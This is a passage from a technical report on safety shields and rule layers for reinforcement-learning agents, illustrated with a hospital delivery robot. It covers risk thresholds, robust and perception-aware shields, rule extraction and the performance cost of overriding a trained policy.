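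The threshold limits the risk of each decision, so the risk over a whole run can exceed it. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps and a 10% limit on the risk of an accident over the whole run. At each step, the agent can play safe or take an action with a 10% chance of an accident. The shield permits the risky action every time, because the agent could still play safe afterwards. An agent that takes it at all four steps has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the threshold, but for thresholds above zero this is true only of single actions.

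Goodall and Belardinelli solve this by giving each step its own risk allowance and making the allowances add up to no more than the limit for the run. If a hospital accepts a 1% chance of an accident over a trip of 500 steps, each step gets 0.002%. The trip then stays within the limit, provided the layer estimates the risks correctly. However, the robot can never take a 0.5% risk, even if that would be its only risk on the trip.

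*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always avoid this kind of compromise. The paper requires a shield to make every policy safe and to leave policies that are already safe unchanged. An ordinary shield does both when the accepted chance of an accident is zero. For any accepted chance between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a five-state task in which no shield can do both.

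For example, suppose a dispatcher sends a hospital robot to the east or west corridor with equal probability. Each corridor has a shortcut with a 2% chance of a collision and a longer route with none, and the hospital accepts a 1% chance per delivery. A robot that takes the shortcut in only one of the corridors has a 1% chance of a collision overall, which is within the limit, but a robot that takes both shortcuts has a 2% chance. The shield observes only one corridor on each delivery, so it cannot distinguish between these robots. If it permits both shortcuts, it fails to stop the robot that exceeds the limit, and if it forbids either one, it interferes with a robot that was within the limit.

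Heck and colleagues therefore settle for safe shields that cannot permit anything more without becoming unsafe. In the hospital, one such shield would permit the east shortcut and forbid the west one. Their software builds these shields from logged runs, adding one permission at a time and keeping it only if the total risk stays within the limit.

They tested this on a simulated delivery drone whose policy did not account for safety and crashed with probability 24%, above the 20% limit. A shield that forbade all avoidable risk eliminated crashes but permitted only 21% of the drone's choices. A shield with a threshold for each action permitted every choice and left the crash rate at 24%. The shield built from logs permitted 66% of choices and kept the crash rate at 20%. However, what this shield permits depends on the order in which the software processes the logs, so a nurse who knows that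 the hospital accepts a 1% risk could not work out from that figure which shortcut the robot may use.

### What "sound" and "optimal" mean

All these calculations require the probability of each outcome, which a hospital can only estimate. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval, such as "between 40% and 60%", and assumes the worst values within these intervals.

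Their shield keeps a risk budget. With every action, the agent also submits a plan for dividing the remaining budget among the states it might reach next. The shield accepts the plan only if the average budget under the worst-case probabilities is no larger than the remaining budget. In the two-corridor example with a budget of 1%, to use the east shortcut, a robot assigns 2% to the east corridor and nothing to the west. If the dispatcher sends it to each corridor half the time, the average is 1% and the shield accepts the plan. If the chance of going east could be as high as 60%, the worst-case average is 1.2% and the shield refuses it.

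Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield is sound and, under further conditions, approximately optimal:

- **Sound** means that every policy that complies with the shield keeps the chance of a violation within the limit, whatever the true probabilities are, as long as they lie inside the intervals.
- **Optimal** means that for every policy that meets the safety limit, some policy that complies with the shield earns at least as high a return. In the approximate version, its return may be lower by a small amount, ε (epsilon).

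Neither word guarantees that the agent will avoid accidents, and "optimal" describes the return that remains possible under the shield, which training may not reach. The result is compatible with the impossibility proof because the agent submits a risk budget along with its action, so the shield receives information about how much risk the robot has reserved for the corridor it did not enter.

When the intervals are estimated from data, soundness is guaranteed only at the confidence level with which they contain the true values, which was 95% in the experiments. The proof of optimality also requires that the shield's simplified states do not merge different histories. Measured against the real environment, the loss of return shrinks only as more data narrow the intervals.

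The experiments covered a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. Shields built as if the estimated probabilities were exact often broke the safety limit when samples were few. The robust shields stayed within the limit, but agents using them earned less reward, and in a slippery version of Pac-Man the smallest samples were not enough to build a robust shield. The researchers measured safety on only 15 episodes per configuration, so the proof is better evidence than the measurements.

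### What engineers have to supply

Each method moves the work somewhere else.

| Method | What engineers must supply |
|---|---|
| Shield against the worst case | Every possible outcome of every action |
| Shield with a risk threshold | Every outcome and its probability |
| Robust shield | Samples of outcomes, plus either a list of the possible outcomes or the smallest probability any of them can have |
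| Switch to a fallback controller | The controller and the states from which it can keep the agent safe |
| Barrier function | Equations of motion and a valid safety margin |

The robust shield needs the extra information because samples alone can't prove that something never happens. Even if nobody slipped in 10,000 observations, slipping may still be possible.

All of them also depend on sensors. A shield can keep the robot out of every state labelled "collision", but, as Könighofer and colleagues point out, it cannot ensure that a vision system recognises an object correctly.

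The number of states is the other limit. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods handle billions of states. Ten features with ten values each already produce ten billion, so engineers leave out features that don't affect safety. The shield for the fire door needs the robot's distance, its speed and whether the door is clear, but not what the robot is carrying.

Rules about smooth movement make the problem larger. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, compute shields for limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) from a record of past positions. A speed limit requires the shield to remember one position, an acceleration limit two and a jerk limit three, and they prove that less memory is not enough in general. In the worst case the computing time grows with

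|S|ᵏ⁺¹ · |A|

where |S| is the number of positions, |A| the number of actions and k the number of remembered positions. With 1,000 positions and an acceleration limit, that is a billion times the number of actions. They save time by solving the speed limit first and discarding the states that already fail it. In one large test, the standard method ran past the 60-second limit, their direct method took 48.1 seconds and the step-by-step method took 19.1. Another test defeated all three. This is time spent before deployment, though. Once a shield exists, it is usually quick to consult, and even the slowest of Heck and colleagues' shields answered about 700 queries per second.

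Current tools save users more programming than modelling. Pranger and Könighofer's TempestPy is a Python library that computes a shield and attaches it to standard reinforcement-learning software, which users previously had to do by hand. Users still have to supply a model, a safety property, a risk threshold and a function that translates the robot's observations into states of the model. If that function maps the robot to the wrong cell, the shield permits the wrong actions. A companion package, MiniGridSafe, writes the model automatically for small grid worlds. A hospital would have to write its own model and keep it small, because TempestPy currently lists every state individually.

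### Rules that something must eventually happen

A robot that never leaves its charging station obeys every rule in this report so far. To prevent this, a hospital might add a rule that the robot must eventually deliver its load. Computer scientists call this a liveness property, as opposed to a safety property. A robot breaks a safety property at an identifiable moment, but no delay proves that it has broken the delivery rule, because it might still deliver the load.

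The simplest solution is to add a deadline. "Deliver within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because the robot has broken it once 30 minutes pass without a delivery, and an ordinary shield can enforce it if the model includes a clock. A deadline is also more useful than "eventually" to a nurse who has to plan around the delivery. Without a deadline, a shield can keep delivery possible, for instance by forbidding detours that would drain the battery before the robot arrives, but this does not make the robot set off.

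Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, go further and enforce the goal itself. Their shield works with policies that choose actions by probability, and it makes actions that lead towards the goal more likely. An adjustable enforcement parameter sets how much more likely. If the robot must keep returning to its charger, staff can set the parameter low while the battery is full and raise it as the battery runs down. Using the shield requires knowing which states can follow which, but not how likely each transition is. Anand and colleagues prove that a low enough setting brings the expected reward as close as desired to the unshielded policy's, provided that the robot can get from any state in which the goal is achievable to any other such state. But a low setting also means fewer visits to the charger, and at any setting, staff cannot tell from the rule alone when the next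 visit will be.

### Repairing a rule when an assumption fails

Some of the assumptions in a shield's model will turn out to be false. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) states these assumptions alongside the rules so that software can check both while the agent runs.

One example is a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original shield is designed on the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the two rules contradict each other and the shield's behaviour is undefined.

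The repair software pauses the agent and weakens the false assumption until it fits what has happened. It then checks whether any controller could still obey all the rules under the weaker assumption. If so, it computes a new shield; otherwise, it also weakens the rules. For the mine, it changed the first rule so that the pump has to run only when the water is high and there is no methane.

The check can also expose an unstated assumption. When the researchers added a rule that high water must always clear eventually, the check failed because methane might stay forever and keep the pump off, so no controller could guarantee the rule. They had to add the assumption that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row. Even then, the shield only keeps it possible to clear the water and does not force the agent to do so.

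In tests where high water and methane occurred together, a fixed shield that enforced both original rules never succeeded, while the repaired shield always did. The researchers also tested repairs in Seaquest, a video game in which a submarine must not run out of oxygen. When oxygen began to run out faster than the shield assumed, the repair kept the oxygen rule and dropped the requirement to reach some of the divers. Repairs can be slow if there are many rules or if assumptions fail often.

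The perfect scores measure obedience to the repaired rules, not the original ones. A miner who had learned that the pump runs whenever the water is high would have been wrong in the situation that triggered the repair. The software records each change in readable form, but this helps the miner only if someone tells them about the change before the water rises.

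## What does a user know inside a rule-governed region?

Where a rule applies, how much a nurse knows about the robot's behaviour depends on the kind of rule and on facts about the sensors and the building that are not in the list of rules.

### Actions, exclusions and outcomes

| Kind of rule | Example | What a user knows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive rule | Stop at an uncleared fire door | The action the robot will attempt | Where it comes to rest, and what it does once the door is clear |
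| Negative rule | Never exceed walking speed near a person | What the robot will not do | Which permitted action it takes |
| Shield | Never enter an uncleared fire doorway | An outcome that will not occur | How the robot avoids it |

A user who guesses at random which of five actions the agent will take is right 20% of the time. At the fire door, knowing the positive rule raises this to 100%. Near a person, knowing the ban on full speed raises it only to 25%, because four actions remain possible.

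A ban can make the next action harder to predict. Suppose the robot's policy chooses full speed with a probability of 90% and four other actions with probabilities of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%. A nurse who always expects full speed is right 90% of the time. When the layer masks full speed and scales up the rest, the other probabilities become 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, so her best guess is right only 40% of the time. This may not matter to her if she wants to cross the corridor, because she only needs to know that the robot won't drive past her at full speed, and the ban ensures that.

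A positive rule determines the robot's command but not its result. On a wet floor, the robot may obey the rule to stop and still slide into the doorway. A shield that accounts for slipping prevents this, but the nurse cannot tell from the shield when the robot will start to brake.

A shield also helps the user predict the next action more at some moments than at others. Könighofer and colleagues explain that an agent that attempts only safe actions behaves as if it had no shield. In the earlier corridor example, the shield allows a robot at speed 3 with 20 free cells ahead to hold its speed or brake, so it does not help her predict which the robot will do. With five free cells at the same speed, the robot has to brake, and she knows as much as she would from a positive rule, provided she can judge its speed and distance as precisely as the software does.

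### How a detector turns a certain rule into a 98% rule

All of this depends on the layer having the right information about the robot's situation. Carr, Jansen and colleagues note in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* that researchers who study shields generally assume perfect sensing, which is unrealistic outside the laboratory.

Suppose the robot's detector misses 2% of the people it passes. The layer then applies the speed rule for the other 98%. For the people it misses, the learned policy is free to choose any speed, so the chance that the robot keeps to walking pace near a person is

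1 − m·f

where m is the share of people the detector misses and f is the share of those cases in which the policy drives too fast. If the policy always drives fast in a corridor it takes to be empty, f is 1 and the rule holds 98% of the time. If it does so half the time, the rule holds 99% of the time. The software has no bug in either case, and its log would show perfect obedience, because the log records only what the detector found.

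AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023) remarks that it feels awkward to describe safety in terms such as "99.5% of pedestrians" correctly identified. One reason is that small error rates add up. A robot that passes 50 people in a shift, with a 2% chance of missing each, has a 64% chance of missing at least one (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). An average can also hide large differences between people. If one person in ten uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses 11% of wheelchair users and 1% of everyone else still misses 2% overall. The robot would then detect a patient in a wheelchair, and so apply the speed rule, only 89% of the time.

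The risk from a 2% miss rate also depends on what the rate counts. A detector that misses a person in 2% of camera images will usually find them in the next image, a fraction of a second later. But if a linen trolley hides someone, the detector misses them in every image for the same reason. False detections are less dangerous but confusing. If the detector mistakes a coat stand for a person, the robot slows down in an empty corridor, and a nurse who knows the rule will wonder who is there.

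### Shields that allow for bad eyesight

A layer can account for uncertainty in the detector's readings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) notes that an ordinary shield classes each action as safe or unsafe and cannot directly use the uncertainty in a noisy sensor reading. The shield it proposes combines the original policy with the noisy readings to produce a safer policy.

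In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) have the perception network output a set of plausible states instead of its single best guess. They size the sets to contain the true state with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and the shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. If the hospital robot's set includes both "empty corridor" and "person ahead", the robot has to drive as though someone were there.

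The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. Raising the required probability made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway, but it also enlarged the sets, so the aircraft more often had no action that was safe in every state in the set. The chosen probability holds only if the images in use resemble those that the researchers used to size the sets. A shield can break this condition because it changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images it gets. The researchers left that problem to future work.

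Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, avoid it by measuring errors separately for each true state, such as how often the camera reports "centre" when the aircraft is one position to the left. These rates do not depend on how often the aircraft is in each position. Since they come from limited data, the researchers give each one an interval. The shield then keeps track of all the beliefs about the current state that fit the readings so far, and permits an action only if it is acceptable with at least a set probability under every one of them. If the intervals contain the true error rates, the chance of staying safe for H steps is at least

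(βγ)ᴴ

Here β is the set probability, and γ is the lowest chance that an acceptable action keeps the agent in the safe set for one more step. With β at 0.95 and γ at 1, the guarantee over 20 steps is only 36%. The agent may do much better, but the user has almost no guarantee over a whole shift.

In 200 simulated taxiing runs of 20 steps each, error rates were based on a real perception system. With each shield at the setting where it failed least, the interval shield failed in 25.5% of runs and got stuck in 21.5%, while a shield that used a single estimate of each error rate failed in 35.5% and got stuck in 15.5%. In a pole-balancing task, where a reading almost identified the true state, every shield tested kept 97% to 99% of runs safe. Better reasoning about errors reduced failures, but much less than having readings that almost identified the true state.

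The guarantee also stops applying if conditions change so much that the intervals are no longer valid. For example, the interval for the detector's miss rate might run from 1% to 3%, but the rate could rise to 6% when the hospital dims its lights at night.

### What the words mean to the software

Even if the sensors are perfect and the robot follows its rule exactly, a user can predict its behaviour wrongly if she interprets the rule differently from how the software defines it. "Near a person" might mean within two metres in the software but within arm's reach to a visitor. The software may count a patient lying in a bed as a person or as part of the bed. "Keep right" means the robot's right, so a visitor walking towards it will find it on her left. A notice for staff should therefore give the software's definitions, including distances.

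The software's definitions can also be coarser than the wording suggests. Tappler and colleagues divided each numerical measurement into ten ranges before extracting rules from agents in driving simulations. A rule about a "close" vehicle would then apply at every distance within a range and stop applying at the end of that range.

### Knowing when a rule applies

The nurse must also be able to tell whether the rule covers her situation. She can see a fire door, but she cannot see whether the building's control system has cleared it. Unless the door or the robot has an indicator light, she knows only that the robot will stop if the door is uncleared. She also needs to know that no conflicting rule outranks this one. For example, a rule about emergency beds might take priority because of a bed around the corner that she cannot see yet.

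The edge of the region is the hardest place to predict. Suppose the speed limit applies within two metres of a person, the robot arrives at 1.8 metres per second, and it can brake at 0.7 metres per second squared. Slowing to a walking pace of 1.4 takes

(1.8² − 1.4²) / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.9 metres

so the robot is still above the limit until it is about 1.1 metres from someone standing still. A layer that checks only the current command would still record that it had applied the rule. On the way out, the learned policy regains control the moment the person is more than two metres away. It may speed up at once, and no rule prevents that. If the distance reading wavers around two metres, the robot may repeatedly speed up and slow down while the person stands still.

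### Two kinds of coverage

The share of states that rules cover can differ widely, in either direction, from the share of steps they cover. In Liu's pendulum task, the rules covered 14.8% of the state cells but 95.7% of the steps taken when Liu combined them into one policy. In the pole-balancing task, the figures were 75.4% and 98.3%. Agents spend most of their time in a small share of their possible states, and Liu extracted the rules from logs of the states they had visited, so the rules covered the cells visited most often.

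Rules for emergencies can cover many states but few of the steps a robot takes. Suppose engineers add "fire alarm sounding", yes or no, to the robot's description of its situation, along with a rule that it must stop whenever the alarm sounds. The alarm is on in half of all possible states, so the rule covers at least 50% of states. If the alarm sounds for ten minutes a month, the rule covers about 0.02% of steps. Coverage of states therefore depends heavily on how engineers describe the world, and coverage of steps depends on what happened during the measurement period. Neither measure is specific to any one person. If coverage across a hospital is 30%, the rules could cover everything the robot does around a nurse in Corridor B and nothing it does around her colleague in Corridor C.

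Rules can cover most of an agent's steps without determining what it does. In the pendulum task, nearly every step had a rule, but rules from different agents prescribed different actions on 89.2% of the combined policy's steps. To predict the action on those steps, a user who knew all the rules would also have needed Liu's method for choosing between them.

If c is the share of steps on which some rule applies, a user's share of correct predictions is

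c·p + (1 − c)·q

where p is how often the user is right when a rule applies and q how often when none does. With c at 30%, p at 98% and q at 50%, the user is right 64% of the time. Coverage supplies only c. It contains no information about q, which depends on the learned policy and on how well people can anticipate it, or about the seriousness of a wrong guess. The remaining steps could all be in empty corridors, or they could include every encounter with a child.

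### Rules that only describe the policy

An enforced rule fails when one of the conditions above fails. An extracted rule can also fail because the policy simply does something else.

*Boolean Decision Rules for Reinforcement Learning Policy Summarisation* (McCarthy, Nair and colleagues, 2022) gives an early example of using rules to predict an agent's actions. The researchers trained agents to cross a five-by-five grid to a goal without stepping into lava, which the agents managed in 97% of test runs. The researchers then recorded what lay in the six squares in front of an agent and what it did next, and used software to search for short, accurate rules that predict its actions. The rules were 80% accurate at predicting whether an agent would move forward or turn, and 84% accurate at predicting whether it would turn left or right.

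The rules in those averages matched the agents' behaviour at very different rates. "Turn if there is lava ahead" matched 99% of the time, but "Turn if there is a wall ahead" matched only 58%, although walking into a wall achieves nothing. Some agents got stuck in one place until time ran out, and a few such runs may account for many of the mismatches. The two rules sound equally sensible, so a reader could not tell from the wording which one to rely on.

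The lava rule's 99% is higher than the 98% for the hospital's speed rule, so an extracted rule can be more accurate than an enforced one. But the hospital's errors come from its detector, which it can test separately and replace with a better one, whereas the lava figure holds only for those agents on those grids. McCarthy and colleagues suggest feeding extracted rules back to the agent as constraints. A layer that forbade moving forward into lava would eliminate the remaining 1%, although users still wouldn't know which way the agent would turn.

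People may also read more into an extracted rule than the agent learned. Tappler and colleagues found that a Pac-Man agent avoided going north when there was a wall to the north and no food that way. The rules they extracted for some other directions held only under several further conditions. Someone who read the rule for north would probably expect the same behaviour in every direction, and would sometimes be wrong.

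### Similar rules, different behaviour

The agents in Liu's September 2026 study had similar extracted rules but behaved differently. Liu extracted the rules by dividing each measurement, such as the angle of the pole, into four ranges and treating each combination of ranges as a cell. A cell got a rule if an agent had taken the same action there at least eight times and on at least 70% of its visits. An early version required 90%, which left so few rules that none applied to any of the combined policy's test decisions.

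Liu compared rule sets using the Jaccard index, the number of rules two sets share divided by the number of distinct rules in the two sets combined. Two sets of 100 rules with 72 in common score 72/128, or 0.56. That was also the average across all pairs of agents in the pole-balancing task. In the pendulum task, the average was 0.10.

The 51.4% agreement on new states comes from a single pair of agents in the pole-balancing task, which has only two actions. The agents' rule sets had an overlap of 0.58, and their rules prescribed the same action in all 77 cells where both had one. Liu measured the agreement by comparing the agents' choices in 10,000 new states, half from each agent's own runs.

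One likely reason is that the cells were too coarse, since two agents can share the same most common action in a cell and still differ in many of its exact states. The agents also behaved very differently in states from each other's runs. One chose the same action 4,994 times out of 5,000 and the other did so all 5,000 times, while the agent that had produced those states split its choices almost evenly. The rules also came from logs of training, when the agents still acted partly at random, whereas the comparison used the finished agents. This difference mattered a great deal when Liu combined the pendulum rules into one policy, but little in the pole-balancing task.

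This is one author's study of two small control tasks. One of the two agents balanced the pole for the full 500 steps, while the other, the worst of the eight, averaged 131, so some disagreement was to be expected. The result shows that agents whose rules largely overlap can still behave differently, but not how often this happens.

If a layer had enforced the 77 shared rules on both of Liu's agents, the agents would have acted identically in the cells those rules cover, regardless of their networks' outputs.

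## How much performance do rules cost when added to a finished policy?

Suppose the hospital switches on its three rules only after the robot has finished training. The learned policy stays the same, so any change in the robot's return comes from the overrides. That change depends on how often the layer overrides the policy and how much worse or better each enforced action is than the one it replaces.

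### What one override costs

Let V(s) be the return the robot can expect from state s if the learned policy makes every choice from there on. The advantage of an action compares taking that action once with leaving the choice to the policy:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

In the earlier example with five actions, the policy drives at full speed, so V is 8.1. Walking pace has a Q-value of 7.3 and therefore an advantage of −0.8. Stopping has a Q-value of 5.1 and an advantage of −3.0. The action the policy would have taken anyway has an advantage of 0. (If a policy chooses by probability, the advantages of its choices average 0.)

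These figures cover a single override, but a real layer may intervene again on the next step. The performance-difference lemma handles repeated overrides. Researchers usually credit it to Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), although *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also cites work by Howard from 1960.

### Adding up the overrides

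*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the lemma by following a run of the new policy, which here is the learned policy plus the rule layer. On average, the advantage of an action equals the reward it brings, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. For the first three steps, with the usual discounting, this gives

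A(s₀,a₀) = r₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)

γA(s₁,a₁) = γr₂ + γ²V(s₂) − γV(s₁)

γ²A(s₂,a₂) = γ²r₃ + γ³V(s₃) − γ²V(s₂)

When we add the lines, γV(s₁) in the first cancels −γV(s₁) in the second, and so on down the run. This leaves r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, the return with the rules, minus V(s₀), the return without them. The discounted advantages therefore add up to exactly the change in return.

For example, the robot is three steps from a delivery worth 10 points, so its expected return is 8.1 when γ is 0.9. The fire door ahead is not cleared for the next two steps. The learned policy would drive straight through, but the rule makes the robot stop both times. Each stop delays the delivery by one step, so the first has a Q-value of 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29 and an advantage of −0.81. The second stop has the same advantage, but it is multiplied by 0.9 because it comes one step later. The total change in return is therefore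 −0.81 − 0.73 = −1.54. Calculated directly, the return is 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 because the robot delivers on the fifth step instead of the third, which is also 1.54 less than 8.1.

The lemma usually appears with an average in place of the sum. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), so

return with rules − return without rules = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A(s,a)

The average runs over the states that the agent visits with the rules switched on, with later steps counting for less. Every step without an override adds 0. If γ is 0.9, the factor 1/(1 − γ) is 10. Suppose the robot spends 5% of its steps in the rule-governed region, and the enforced action there has an average advantage of −2. The change in return is

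10 × 0.05 × (−2) = −1.0

This is a loss of about 12% for a robot whose expected score would otherwise be 8.1 points. A rule that applied on 1% of steps but had an average advantage of −10 would cause the same loss.

For tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* gives a formula without discounting. The average performance loss per run is the average number of overrides times the average loss per override. For example, if a rule overrides the agent at four fire doors per run and each override loses half a point, the agent loses two points per run.

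The next table applies the lemma to the hospital's three rules, with invented shares.

| Rule | Share of steps with an override | Average advantage of the enforced action | Change in return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at uncleared fire doors | 2% | −3.0 | −0.60 |
| Walking speed near people | 10% | −0.8 | −0.80 |
| Keep right in Corridor B | 15% | −0.1 | −0.15 |

The speed rule reduces performance more than the fire-door rule, although the fire-door rule is the most noticeable because it stops the robot. The keep-right rule causes the most overrides but reduces performance the least, so high coverage does not by itself mean a large performance loss. A rule can even apply on every step without reducing performance if the policy already does what the rule requires.

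Engineers can add up the last column only if they measured all three rows with all three rules active, because each rule changes how often the others apply. The return also includes only what the designers chose to reward. If they gave no points for not frightening patients, the speed rule lowers the robot's score by 0.80 but may not leave the hospital worse off.

### When a rule leads the agent somewhere unfamiliar

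Adding up the advantages on the steps in old logs where a rule would have applied can give a wrong estimate of the performance lost to the rule. The lemma uses the states that the agent visits with the rules on, and the old logs were recorded without them. In the fire-door run, the robot used to drive straight through, so the old logs would contain only one step at the door. The estimated loss would be 0.81, about half the true loss.

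A rule can also send the agent into states that it rarely saw in training. Suppose the robot learned to drive along the left wall of Corridor B, and the keep-right rule now holds it on the other side, where it has almost no experience. If the policy drove equally well there, the rule might lower the expected return only from 8.0 to 7.9. But suppose that in one case out of five, the policy reacts badly to the unfamiliar view and the robot hesitates for ten steps. The return in those cases falls to 7.9 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 2.8, and the average loss from the override rises from 0.1 to about 1.1. Nearly all of that loss comes from what the learned policy does after the override.

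The network's Q-values may not reveal a loss in performance, because they are least reliable where the network had the least training. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) proves a more general form of the lemma in which V can be any estimate of the values, even a poor one. The sum is still correct, but steps without an override no longer add 0, because each includes the estimate's error at that point. An engineer who adds up only the losses recorded at overrides leaves those errors out. Running the robot with the rules on, in simulation or in an empty corridor, is a more reliable test.

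How well a policy performs when rules override its actions may depend on how it was trained. Tappler and colleagues remark that enforcing rules does not work well on agents trained with PPO, an algorithm that learns only from what its current policy does. They do not explain why, but one plausible reason is that such an agent gets little training in states its own policy avoids. Training with the rules in place would provide that experience. For safety filters, one kind of rule layer, a theorem gives conditions under which such training does not reduce performance. However, this is not an option when the rules are added to a finished policy.

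### Rules that raised the score

If a policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, so rules can only lower its return or leave it unchanged. Most learned policies are not optimal, and a rule that corrects a mistake raises the return. Such rules cannot be found from the network's Q-value estimates, because the agent already takes the action with the highest estimate and any override has an equal or lower one.

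Tappler and colleagues searched for rules of this kind with a four-stage method called LEGIBLE. They tested it on six Pac-Man levels (three sizes, each with and without power pellets) and on five driving tasks, such as merging onto a motorway. They trained five agents for each task.

1. **Mining.** They recorded 600 games by each agent. A tool called LIME, which varies an input slightly and measures the effect on the decision, estimated how much each feature mattered to each action. A rule-learning algorithm then looked for short rules that fitted the recordings and used the features that mattered. For negative rules, it looked for situations in which an action had the lowest Q-value. The researchers discarded rules that applied less than 1% of the time or fell short of the 90% accuracy threshold.
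2. **Generalising.** They used symmetries of each task to turn one rule into several. In Pac-Man, the rotation to other compass directions covers everything in the condition, including the directions of food, ghosts and walls, and drops map coordinates. In the driving tasks, they extended rules about one nearby vehicle to other vehicles, and mirrored rules about moving to the left lane to cover the right.
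3. **Testing.** They enforced each resulting set of rules by itself, for 250 games in Pac-Man and 100 in the driving tasks, and checked whether the average reward was significantly higher than without rules.
4. **Combining.** They went through the sets that had passed, added each to a growing collection, and kept it only if the average reward rose again.

The agents' networks did not change at any stage. The table shows the average reward per game, along with the reward of agents that trained twice as long and had no rules. The last two columns show the share of rule sets that passed the test in the third stage, for LEGIBLE and for random rules of similar length and form.

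| Task | Learned policy | With selected rules | Twice the training, no rules | LEGIBLE sets that passed | Random sets that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 1023.6 | 1268.9 | 1018.4 | 13% | 1% |
| Small, no power pellets | 450.6 | 635.7 | 447.9 | 11% | 3% |
| Pac-Man, medium | 1339.6 | 1601.1 | 1371.4 | 8% | 4% |
| Medium, no power pellets | 840.9 | 1050.2 | 789.4 | 9% | 0% |
| Pac-Man, original | 1590.5 | 2013.6 | 1552.4 | 16% | 0% |
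| Original, no power pellets | 784.8 | 1194.8 | 796.4 | 14% | 3% |
| Highway | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 | 5% | 14% |
| Highway, fast version | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 | 12% | 20% |
| Merging | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 | 16% | 24% |
| Intersection | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 | 12% | 0% |
| Roundabout | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 | 11% | 6% |

The selected rules raised the average reward in all eleven tasks. In the original Pac-Man level, the gain was 27%, with standard errors of 51.5 points without rules and 28.8 with them, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.2-point gain in the intersection task could be noise, because the standard errors there were 0.7 and 0.5.

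One of the helpful rules forbade going north into a wall, but walking into a wall only wastes a step, which loses the agent one point. An agent gets 10 points for a pellet, 200 for a scared ghost and 500 for finishing the level, and loses 500 if a dangerous ghost catches it. Most of a 423-point gain must therefore come from the other rules and from what the agents did with the steps they saved.

Doubling the training did not help much in Pac-Man, so the rules corrected mistakes that more training did not fix. In the highway task, doubling the training raised the reward by 65%, which suggests that the original agents were far from fully trained and that rules could help them a lot. Even random rules passed the test more often there than LEGIBLE's rules. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their symmetries may not fit such tasks well, or that the policies had other faults that random rules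 happened to correct.

The performance measure may also have favoured the rules. Each game's score was the undiscounted sum of its rewards, but the agents had been trained to maximise discounted return. With γ at 0.8 in the driving tasks, a reward 20 steps away counted for about 1% of its value in training. A rule that gives up a little reward now to prevent a crash later can therefore raise the score even where the policy was doing well by its training objective.

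### Why LEGIBLE does not show that rules are free

Only 5% to 16% of LEGIBLE's rule sets brought a significant gain. (The paper's text gives the range as 5% to 24%, but the 24% is for the random rules.) In the original Pac-Man level, about 19 of 122 sets per agent did so, and the final collection kept about four of them. Up to 5% of sets with no effect can also pass the significance test, so many of the sets that passed in the highway task may have passed by chance.

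The remaining 84% to 95% of rule sets matter more to a hospital. The published figures do not separate the sets that made no difference from those that lowered the reward, so they cannot be used to estimate how much a typical rule lowers the reward.

LEGIBLE's rules were also less likely to hurt performance than a hospital's would be. They came from the agent's own behavior, so in the situations where the researchers found a rule, enforcing it changed the agent's action at most about a tenth of the time. Only the rotated or mirrored versions could cause many overrides, and the researchers kept those only if the reward rose. The hospital's fire-door rule contradicts the learned policy at every uncleared door, and the hospital will keep it regardless of its effect on the score.

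The study shows that adding rules to a finished policy need not lower its performance, and that a few readable lines can easily correct a policy's mistakes. A hospital could use the same procedure to find extra rules that don't lower performance. It would still have to measure the effect of each rule it needs anyway.

### Trading accuracy for coverage

Researchers have measured more systematically how much performance is lost as rules decide more cases in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples to predict labels for new cases. In *Gaining Free or Low-Cost Transparency with Interpretable Partial Substitute*, Wang (2019) put a hybrid rule set in front of a finished model that people cannot read. If a positive rule applies to a case, the answer is yes. If no positive rule applies but a negative rule does, the answer is no, and the model decides all remaining cases.

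The rules come from a search that tries to make the following sum as small as possible:

error rate + θ₁ × number of rules − θ₂ × coverage

The weights θ₁ and θ₂ (theta) determine how the search trades off error, coverage (a share of cases) and the number of rules. With θ₂ at 0.1, the search accepts up to one extra percentage point of error for every ten points of coverage gained. With θ₁ at 0.01, an additional rule must reduce error by at least one point or increase coverage by at least ten.

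Wang varied the weights and looked for the largest coverage that did not reduce accuracy. The first four rows of the table are for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and the last is for a neural network.

| Prediction | Accuracy of the unreadable model | Largest coverage at no loss |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency among young people, from a survey | 91% | 82% |
| Credit card default | 82% | 91% |
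| Reoffending after prison | 73% | 82% |
| Hospital readmission of diabetes patients | 64% | 10% |
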